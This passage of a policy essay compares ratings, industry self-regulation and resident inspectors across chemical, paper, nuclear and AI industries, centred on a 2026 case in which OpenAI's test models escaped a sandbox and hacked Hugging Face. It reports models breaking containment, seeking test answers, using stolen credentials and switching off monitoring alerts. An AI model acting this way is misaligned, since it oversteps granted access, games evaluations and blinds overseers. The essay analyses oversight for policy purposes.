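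The three companies from the first audit had narrowed their gaps considerably. The other two, Amazon and Kairos, had gaps about as large as the first three originally had. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos should have improved too. The study covers only five companies, but the researchers tested the products themselves, so no company could raise its result by publishing a better document.

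A larger study of environmental ratings, *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010), examined several hundred American companies after a rating agency for socially responsible investors expanded its coverage. It measured the pollution that companies reported to the Toxics Release Inventory. Many companies received their first rating through the expansion, for reasons unrelated to their conduct, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rating from other causes.

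Poor ratings changed companies' conduct. Companies with poor first ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did, and the difference came mainly from companies in highly regulated industries and those with cheap ways to improve.

Several AI developers have answered a survey or published an existing policy, which takes little effort. They have been much slower to make more demanding changes. In July 2025 the institute asked every company to publish a first concrete plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Fortune's report on the winter grades singled out the lack of such plans, and no company had yet scored above a D in this area. By the following summer the best grade was a D+, and reviewers still found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

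Companies have also offered statements in place of commitments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. Each made a slowdown or pause conditional on other leading companies stopping at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

Praise did not keep a demanding safety test in use either. In summer 2025, reviewers commended Anthropic as the only company to have tested, in a trial with human participants, whether its flagship model would help someone make a biological weapon. A year later, the institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed. Anthropic reasonably complains that these trials take too long, but a good grade was not enough to make the company or its rivals solve that problem.

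The largest recent change in practice followed an accident. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra and paused a large training run. The attack drew much bad press, so reputational pressure may have contributed. But OpenAI had also just learned that its models could break into another company, which would have been a good reason to monitor them more closely even without press coverage.

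## Does a small number of firms make reputational pressure stronger or weaker?

Outsiders can examine each AI developer closely because there are perhaps seven to watch, compared with thousands of polluting plants. But some of what made bad publicity painful for polluters is absent in AI.

### Why seven companies should be easier to shame

SaferAI's researchers could explain 780 scores because they had only twelve safety frameworks to read. Scoring all 22,000 plants in the first Toxics Release Inventory in the same detail would have meant explaining 1.4 million. The owner of a dirty plant could reasonably hope that no journalist would pick it out of the list. With so few AI developers to watch, OpenAI is much harder to overlook. Within a week of one model's release, the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53.

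The leading developers are also well known, so they have more reputation to lose. For *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked business students which chemical companies they recognised, by name or by brand. The better-known companies were more likely to join a programme meant to restore the industry's reputation.

Employees can single out a company too. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public post calling for a pause in AI development. But ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that both companies used the post to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders, when they were hoping to sell shares to the public soon.

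A small industry may also police itself, because one company's accident can damage all the others. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the head of Detroit Edison told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes the speech to explain why nuclear companies began to watch one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that AI developers share this kind of risk, and that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry.

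A shared reputation gives each company a reason to be careful, but not a strong enough one. Suppose a precaution would spare the industry an expected $700 million in lost business. If seven equal companies share that loss, each would save $100 million and would pay up to that much for the precaution. In an industry of 1,500 equal companies, each would save less than $500,000, so having few companies makes the incentive much stronger. But a precaution costing $200 million would not be worth it to any one of the seven, even though it would save the industry three and a half times its cost. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the industry, and a company that delays a model to take the precaution may lose customers to the other six.

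Trout adds that good intentions would not solve the problem, because when several developers each judge for themselves whether a model is safe to release, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of making a serious misjudgement, the chance that at least one does is 30 per cent with seven developers and 64 per cent with twenty. Having fewer companies reduces this risk, but even seven need some way of checking one another.

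### First place with a C+

Having few firms can weaken reputational pressure because critics may have no better performer to cite. Campaigners against a chemical plant could point to a cleaner one that made the same product, but critics of Anthropic have no such example. Its C+ was the highest overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, so the company could truthfully advertise that it ranked first, even though the grade was mediocre.

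A ranking of a few companies also doesn't show a decline they all share. The index's reviewers said its top four companies had all weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments. If thousands of chemical plants had relaxed their standards together, some competitor would almost certainly have stood out as cleaner. The inventory also counted pounds, so everyone could have seen the total rise.

Because there are few leading developers, a customer who leaves one in protest will probably end up with another that has made similar compromises. Many customers also cannot judge the risk. Trout notes that people can see how reliable a chatbot is from day to day, but even business customers struggle to evaluate rarer and more distant dangers.

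It is also unclear whether the public could punish the industry as a whole. Taylor and Wolak point out that nuclear companies feared for their survival because there are other ways to make electricity. Banks had less to fear after the 2008 financial crisis because people regarded finance as essential to the economy. AI increasingly resembles finance in this respect. Trout writes that administrations of both parties have come to see the AI industry as critical to national security and the economy, which makes the government more likely to rescue it after a disaster and less likely to shut it down.

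### India's paper mills

India's Green Rating Project is a good test of what an outside group can do by grading a few large polluters. The Centre for Science and Environment, one of the country's best-known campaign groups, started it in 1997 to make up for weak regulation. It began with all 28 pulp and paper mills that could produce more than 100 tons a day, which together made 59 per cent of India's pulp and paper.

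Each mill filled in a detailed questionnaire, and the project's inspectors compared the answers with records from local regulators and other sources. The project then gave each mill a score out of 100 and a rating of up to five leaves. Manmohan Singh, who later became prime minister, released the ratings in July 1999, and every major Indian daily covered the event.

*Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (Powers, Blackman and colleagues, 2008) used data from 1996 to 2003 on the 22 mills that the project rated again in 2004. In the first rating, about a third of them had received one leaf and none had received more than three. The study compared changes in pollution at the one-leaf mills with changes at the higher-rated mills, allowing for each mill's size, raw materials, input prices and water permits, and for any steady trend in technology.

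The rating had no significant effect on the average mill, but the one-leaf mills improved. For a typical one-leaf mill, the study estimated how far two kinds of water pollution fell over the whole period and how far they would have fallen without the rating.

| Pollution per ton of product | Fall with the rating | Estimated fall without it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended solids (particles in the water) | 65% | 46% |
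| Chemical oxygen demand (a measure of organic pollution) | 63% | 54% |

By 2003 a one-leaf mill was releasing about 35 per cent less suspended solids than it would have without the rating, and this result is statistically significant. The difference in oxygen demand could be due to chance. *Does Disclosure Reduce Pollution?* (2011), the peer-reviewed version, kept the conclusion that only the dirty mills responded.

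Powers and colleagues found the steepest falls in pollution in 1999, but their years are Indian fiscal years, which end in March, so the drop came before the public had seen any ratings. The project had contacted the mills in January 1998, and their managers may have cleaned up because they knew a rating was coming. The project also sent each mill a profile of its own pollution before publication, so some managers may simply have learned something useful. Or the dirtiest mills may have had an unusually bad year before the rating and then returned to normal. The study can't rule out this last possibility because it has no unrated mills for comparison.

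Even if the ratings caused the improvement, regulators may have contributed to it. Mills in wealthier districts cut their suspended solids more, but Powers and colleagues could not tell whether residents had pressured the mills directly or local regulators had become stricter. Five of the original 28 mills closed before the second rating, and environmental protests were an important reason in at least two cases.

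The better mills responded little to their ratings, even though the best of the 22 had scored below 50 out of 100. This is discouraging for AI, because it suggests that ratings would put more pressure on a company like xAI than on Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models may well be more dangerous.

### The chemical industry's velvet glove

American chemical companies tried to repair their shared reputation by regulating themselves. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, partly because of Bhopal. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers' Association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

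Responsible Care's six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them choose their own targets, much as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. For example, a company had to commit to "ongoing reduction" of its waste but could decide how much. Each year it assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to verify. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

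King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies, using inventory data for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each release by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and because members tended to be large, they owned about a third of the plants.

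Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved no faster than companies outside the programme. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time. This second test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It is safest to conclude that the programme did not help, without claiming that it did harm.

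King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen". After an accident, a company could point to the codes as proof of its good intentions, and outsiders found it harder to tell careful members from careless ones. The industry could protect its reputation by changing people's opinions without changing its plants. AI developers could use safety frameworks the same way, since twelve companies can each say they have one.

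Outside criticism may have improved the programme. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). According to a federal government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. King also argues that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance.

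### Nuclear operators inspect one another

Nuclear power is the best-known example of successful self-regulation in a small industry. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The industry had 26 utilities and 66 sites in 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

INPO sends a team of its own staff and experts from other utilities to each plant about every two years. About 13,000 of these outside experts had taken part by 2010. The plant's chief executive hears the criticism in person from people who do the same job elsewhere. A poor assessment can raise the plant's insurance premium because the utilities' own insurance company considers INPO's ratings. The insurer also requires its customers to be INPO members. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to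 shut plants down, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, described the results to a presidential commission in 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. In the 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year, and by 2010 the average was zero. Workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six, and reactors' output had risen from 63 per cent of their maximum to about 91 per cent.

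Some of this improvement would probably have happened without INPO. Taylor and Wolak's figures show that reactors' output had been rising since the early 1970s, when it was below 50 per cent. Utilities also had a commercial reason to keep their plants running. INPO missed serious problems too. Lochbaum (2008) points out that because INPO's standards are stricter than the government's, a plant that breaks federal rules must already have fallen below INPO's standards without anyone correcting it. The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which came close to a serious accident, was one such case. Still, Rees treats self-regulation as a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of the change, and most later writers agree.

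But INPO succeeded without publicity. It keeps its reports confidential, according to a presentation published by CSIS. The pressure on its members comes from other executives, the insurer and, in the last resort, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can revoke a plant's licence. King and Lenox write that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Trout, citing Rees, describes how INPO got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO and the NRC still work together, and jointly prepared the latest US nuclear safety report, which the NRC published in May 2026.

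| | Green Rating Project | Responsible Care, 1990–96 | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 28 mills | 130 to 160 members | 26 utilities |
| Who checked them | A campaign group with its own inspectors | The companies themselves | Visiting teams from INPO and other utilities |
| Who received the verdict | The public | The trade association | Executives, the insurer and sometimes the regulator |
| Regulators' part | Supplied data; may have become stricter after the ratings | No formal part in the programme | Could shut a plant or revoke its licence |
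| Result | Dirty mills cut one main pollutant; cleaner mills did not respond | No faster improvement than at other companies | Large improvement, only partly due to INPO |

The two smaller groups did better, which fits the theory that a few companies can police one another or feel outside pressure more strongly. But both groups also had someone outside the companies checking the facts, and three cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Having few firms probably makes good checking easier, but it doesn't make up for a lack of checking.

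AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but the two industries have little else in common. Ellis listed the advantages INPO had: one accident that transformed the industry, regional utilities that competed less with one another, nearly identical technology, and no secrets to protect. AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods. Their closest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, and Trout thinks it has a very long way to go.

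*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) suggests that the frontier AI industry could reproduce some of the conditions that made nuclear self-regulation work, including peer pressure, fragile public trust and a constant threat of government action. The threat of federal action is faint. President Trump has called talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax", and a White House official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that worried companies had every right to "throttle their models" themselves.

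### Small watchdogs and large companies

The Indian campaign group sent its own inspectors to check what the mills reported, whereas AI watchdogs mostly rely on what companies publish or choose to show them. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack from outside OpenAI, but it needed the company's co-operation to study what the agents had done. In September 2026 OpenAI published a procedure for reporting incidents, also voluntary, with outside auditors for the more complicated cases. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that such steps were good but depended on the companies' "goodwill".

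This dependence limits how freely a watchdog can speak, because an evaluator that offends one of seven AI developers may lose access to a large part of what it studies. By contrast, a newspaper that offended a chemical company in 1989 could still get the next year's figures from the government.

Having few companies also means having few independent experts. Critics have attacked METR for its staff's links to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR says it takes no funding from the leading developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials reply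 that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

Experience inside a developer is hard to replace, and none of these links shows that METR softened its findings. But a reader who distrusts METR cannot easily find an equally expert group without such links, whereas anyone could check a newspaper's list of polluters by adding up the pounds of pollution.

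The advocacy groups are far smaller than the companies they criticise. Encode, which campaigned for SB 53, had three full-time employees in October 2025, not counting its founder, Sneha Revanur, who was still at college. Revanur was later one of the seven reviewers who graded OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute. In a larger field, the institute could more easily have found a reviewer whose organisation had not publicly fought one of the companies.

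### OpenAI's subpoenas

That fight began in August 2025, when a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home during dinner. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project, and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston.

The subpoenas came out of OpenAI's court battle with Elon Musk, who was challenging its plan to restructure. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating. Johnston said OpenAI wanted every document relating to its governance and investors, which he said meant in practice a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public the group had talked to about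 the restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with its commercial rivals. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said it had not fully disclosed its funding. He also pointed out that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. Encode and Johnston denied that Musk funded them. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and by October it had heard nothing more from OpenAI.

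Kwon's explanation justifies asking who funded Encode's work, since the group had taken a side in the case, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state safety bill. Calvin believed the company was using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Whatever the intention, a large company can pay for many such demands, while a group of three people may have to stop other work to answer one.

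The subpoenas did not silence either group. Calvin criticised OpenAI again in 2026, and the Midas Project later accused it of breaking SB 53 twice. The subpoenas also brought OpenAI bad publicity, including criticism from its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career. If the subpoenas deterred people from starting new groups, or donors from getting involved, there would be no similar record of it.

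A company has more to gain from wearing down a watchdog in a small industry than in a large one. The Midas Project watches only a handful of companies, and few other groups do the same work, so each of those companies would benefit noticeably if the group stopped. A single chemical plant could have expected little benefit from wearing down a group that watched thousands of other plants.

### Can shareholders put pressure on Anthropic?

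Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so investors can react immediately to news about its safety. Investors in polluting companies did react to the inventory, though only slightly. Investors can also react to an outside group's grades. Gupta and Goldar, cited by Powers and colleagues, found that Indian companies' share prices fell significantly after they received poor ratings from the Green Rating Project.

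Even a slight investor reaction could cost a very large company's shareholders a lot of money. The average polluter's loss was $4.1 million, or about 0.27 per cent of the value of a company worth $1.5 billion. The same percentage fall would cost the shareholders of a $1 trillion company $2.7 billion. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Anthropic is also more exposed than Google, Meta or Microsoft, which have been publicly traded for years but whose profits come largely from other businesses. For the same reason, King and Lenox expected diversified companies to worry less about the chemical industry's reputation. Among the Indian mills, those that were their owner's only plant cut suspended solids more than those belonging to bigger groups, although partly because they had been dirtier at the start.

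Such a reaction will be hard to detect. Researchers could detect a small average loss among polluters because they had data on many companies. Suppose Anthropic's shares typically move by 3 per cent a day for unrelated reasons. To distinguish an average fall of 0.27 per cent from chance with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a researcher would need about 470 separate pieces of bad safety news.

Investors may also disagree with watchdogs about pause commitments. Honoring one means giving up revenue while rivals carry on, so shareholders who care mainly about the next few years might welcome a company's decision to drop it.

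## What can a regulator see and do that outsiders cannot?

Investors, raters and watchdogs can react only to what becomes public. A regulator can demand documents that a company wants to keep private, and can ask a court to order the company to change what it does. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of how much those powers add, because outsiders had been reading OpenAI's safety documents closely for months before it, and California's attorney general investigated the company afterwards.

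### The attack

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken in with a malicious dataset and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

*How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives OpenAI's account of the incident. The company was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It ran the models in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to move through the company's research network to a computer with internet access. According to OpenAI, the models worked out that Hugging Face might store the answers to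 the test. They broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, among other methods.

California alleges in its complaint that the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. It stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing.

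### What outsiders knew beforehand

A careful reader of OpenAI's documents could have seen that this kind of attack was possible. OpenAI had rated the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. Nolan reported that OpenAI had admitted in February that it reviewed its staff's use of an earlier model only after the fact, though it denied the Midas Project's claim that this broke SB 53.

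The documents contained much less about how OpenAI ran its tests. System cards mostly describe the safeguards on a product that customers can use. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed such safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it assured the public it kept those sessions under strict control. Outsiders could not check this assurance.

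The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources, and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. Any such signs would presumably have been in the company's own records. On 20 July, after the Hugging Face attack had ended, OpenAI told the public about a separate failure, in which an unreleased model got out of its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

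At that point, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed any failure to contain a model, according to KQED. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had similar failures and not disclosed them.

### Did SB 53 require a report?

KQED reported that California's law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

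This is right about most of the definition but does not fully consider one part. The law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring can also be a reportable incident, even if nobody is hurt, when it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This part of the definition contains the exclusion for tests, which covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to elicit hacking and had not asked the models to escape, so there is a decent argument that the exclusion did not apply.

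OpenAI would have had other defences. Exploiting a flaw in a package service is not obviously deception, and the company could have denied that the attack showed a greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A developer that does not want to report can resolve these doubts in its own favour, because officials may never learn of the incident.

A report would not have told them much anyway. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face or a watchdog could have sent one, though outsiders can report only incidents they have noticed.

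### What the attorney general found out

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve its records of the incident and protect employees who reported wrongdoing. They also told the company to stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show they could be run safely, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama followed with a subpoena that month, which it announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

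Bonta sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua. About two thirds were therefore unknown to the public, including the groups that read what OpenAI publishes.

The complaint does not say whether OpenAI gave the figure in answer to a subpoena or in conversation, but the office that received it had the power to compel an answer. The figure does not show how serious the 80 incidents were. Some may have been trivial and others as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

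Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If so, four months after the attack the state knew how many incidents there were but very little about most of them. A subpoena gives a regulator the right to information, but a company can answer slowly or narrowly, and the regulator may then have to go to court. An inspector already stationed at the company could have asked to see the logs the week of the attack.

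OpenAI disputes this account. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), company spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office. Other developers plausibly have the same problem, but that is a reason to investigate them too. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

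The state also relied on public material. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI's openness after the attack gave the state some of its evidence, and other developers may remember that when they decide how much to publish.

### A lawsuit based on older laws

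Bonta's complaint does not appear to include a claim under SB 53. Its caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which generally bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and a Civil Code section on public nuisances. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), which summarizes the full complaint, lists the same two grounds. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair, and that break-ins by its agents interfered with other people's property.

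The choice makes sense, because SB 53 mainly punishes broken promises, missing reports and false statements. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own "internal policies", but that would violate SB 53 only if those policies were also in the framework the company wrote for the law. Under the nuisance law, the state can ask for a remedy without showing that the company broke a promise.

The size of the penalties would depend on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could produce a much larger sum.

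OpenAI has more to fear from the other remedies. Bonta wants a court to order the company to stop the alleged practices, surrender any profits it made from them and remove the nuisance. No watchdog or rater can do anything comparable. But a civil case can take years, and by the time a judge rules on OpenAI's July 2026 safeguards, the company will have replaced the models they were meant to contain. Vinyas also calls the orders the state is requesting somewhat underspecified. Some other states have filed lawsuits seeking to stop OpenAI from evaluating or developing new models until a third party has verified its safeguards.

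On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that now contain xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same law as the state's lawsuit. It lists incidents that include an OpenAI agent entering an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending a false report to the Philadelphia police.

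The sources for those incidents are newspaper articles. The non-profits could demand internal documents if their case goes ahead, but Bonta could issue a subpoena before suing anyone. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and they cannot collect civil penalties.

The non-profits' best evidence about Anthropic came from a document written for a regulator. In a filing for its share sale, Anthropic warned that an AI catastrophe could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission and can be liable for leaving them out, so they have good reason to be frank.

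### The cost of inspecting seven companies

Governments like disclosure partly because inspection is expensive. EPA would have needed 44,000 people, more than twice its workforce, to station two permanent inspectors at each of the 22,000 facilities in the first Toxics Release Inventory.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at American nuclear plants, because there are few enough plants to make this practical. It began its resident inspector programme in 1978 and expanded it after the Three Mile Island accident. A typical site has at least two inspectors, who work there every day, watch the operators, read maintenance records and can go where they like without notice. Fees from nuclear companies fund most of the commission's budget.

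Suppose a regulator put a team of 20 inside each of seven AI developers, at $400,000 a year per person. The 140 inspectors would cost $56 million a year, which a fee on the developers could cover. SB 53's planning duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so seven such companies would have at least $3.5 billion between them, and the fee would take at most 1.6 per cent of it. The real companies are far bigger, so the actual percentage would be lower. The cost per person is a guess, and possibly a low one given what AI researchers earn, but doubling it would raise the maximum to only 3.2 per cent.

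Cost is therefore a weak reason to rely on publicity for AI developers, though it was a strong one for chemical plants.

### What inspectors might miss

A resident team at OpenAI would probably not have found the flaw in the package service, which OpenAI's own engineers had missed. But it could have noticed that the company was running hundreds of agents with their cyber safeguards switched off, in an environment with a route to the internet. OpenAI did not know for days that the agents had got out. An inspector could have asked who was watching them and what would happen if an alarm went off at night.

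Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. Outsiders have to rely on a developer's own account of how well this works. A regulator's resident team could test it by having an agent misbehave deliberately and checking whether the misbehavior was detected.

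Resident inspectors have a mixed record in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole in the reactor's lid over several years. The commission's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant's owner postpone a shutdown for inspection, largely to spare the owner the expense.

Large American banks also have examiners working inside them full time, but these examiners can still depend on what the bank chooses to show them. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase when the bank's traders in London lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports, and that the examiners began asking about the trades only after Bloomberg and the Wall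 Street Journal had reported the traders' huge positions.

These failures are reasons to give inspectors direct access to logs and test systems. They don't show that banks or reactors would be safer without inspectors, although outsiders spotted the problem at JPMorgan before inspectors did.

### Expertise and capture

The best objection to regulator review is that governments lack people who understand frontier models. California has only begun to build a team. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation in the attorney general's office.

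A regulator would need fewer than 200 specialists because there are so few companies to inspect, and governments already employ some. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both tested GPT-5.3-Codex. Many of the most useful questions about the Hugging Face attack, such as which machines could reach the internet, required only ordinary knowledge of computer security.

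Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to prevent. An inspector who spends years inside one company will make friends there and may hope for a job. The nuclear commission moves its resident inspectors to another site after a few years for this reason, and a regulator of seven developers could do the same. The regulator could also publish its inspection reports, with secrets removed, so that watchdogs could see when it had become too lenient.

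Companies can also shape the rules to favour themselves. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune that the extra costs could create a "moat" that protects large developers from smaller ones. OpenAI said its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary. A law could keep SB 53's revenue threshold so that new companies would not have to pay for them.

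### Speed and the light touch

AI changes quickly, which is a good argument against a detailed rulebook but a weaker one against inspectors, who can look at whatever the company is doing that week. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test of an unreleased model, so a regulator that examined only published frameworks and finished products would not have examined that test.

California legislators deliberately chose a milder law in SB 53. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "light-touch approach" and noted that it prescribed no particular standards for the plans. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents the case for this approach, which is that disclosure can provide the information future policy will need. A legislature that does not yet know which safeguards work would do better to find out before requiring any.

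The reason was also political. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. One version of it would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and required independent audits from 2028, according to the same committee's analysis of that bill. Newsom wrote in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that SB 53 was meaningful and something the governor would sign. He still thinks the law is strong but that more work remains.

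The political argument for SB 53 is stronger than the claim about information. Passing a weak law is better than failing to pass a strong one, and California's older laws were available when something went wrong. But in this case the public system did not produce the information needed for policy, and the public had no report on most of the 80 incidents.

Developers might even find inspectors easier to accept than more disclosure, because an inspector can read a secret document without publishing it. In December 2025 xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta over a different state law, which requires companies to disclose what data they trained their models on, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports. But inspection requires the public to trust the inspector, and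 some people will reasonably worry about giving any government a permanent view inside the companies that build such powerful systems.

### Fines that other employers hear about

Publicity and inspection also work well together. The economist Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) examines the effects of press releases that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing in 2009 about employers that broke workplace-safety rules. OSHA generally issued one when the proposed fine exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000.

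OSHA would normally have issued a press release about an employer fined $41,000 but not about one fined $39,000, although the two were probably much alike. Johnson therefore compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each of them. After a press release, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as one press release produced. The evidence suggested employers were mainly worried about how their workers would react.

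This is far stronger evidence that publicity works than anything in the record of AI ratings, but OSHA was publicising the results of inspections. An inspector had visited the workplace, found specific violations and proposed a fine. When the Midas Project accuses a developer of breaking its framework, the developer can reply that the group has misread the document or does not know what happened inside the company, and the dispute usually goes no further.

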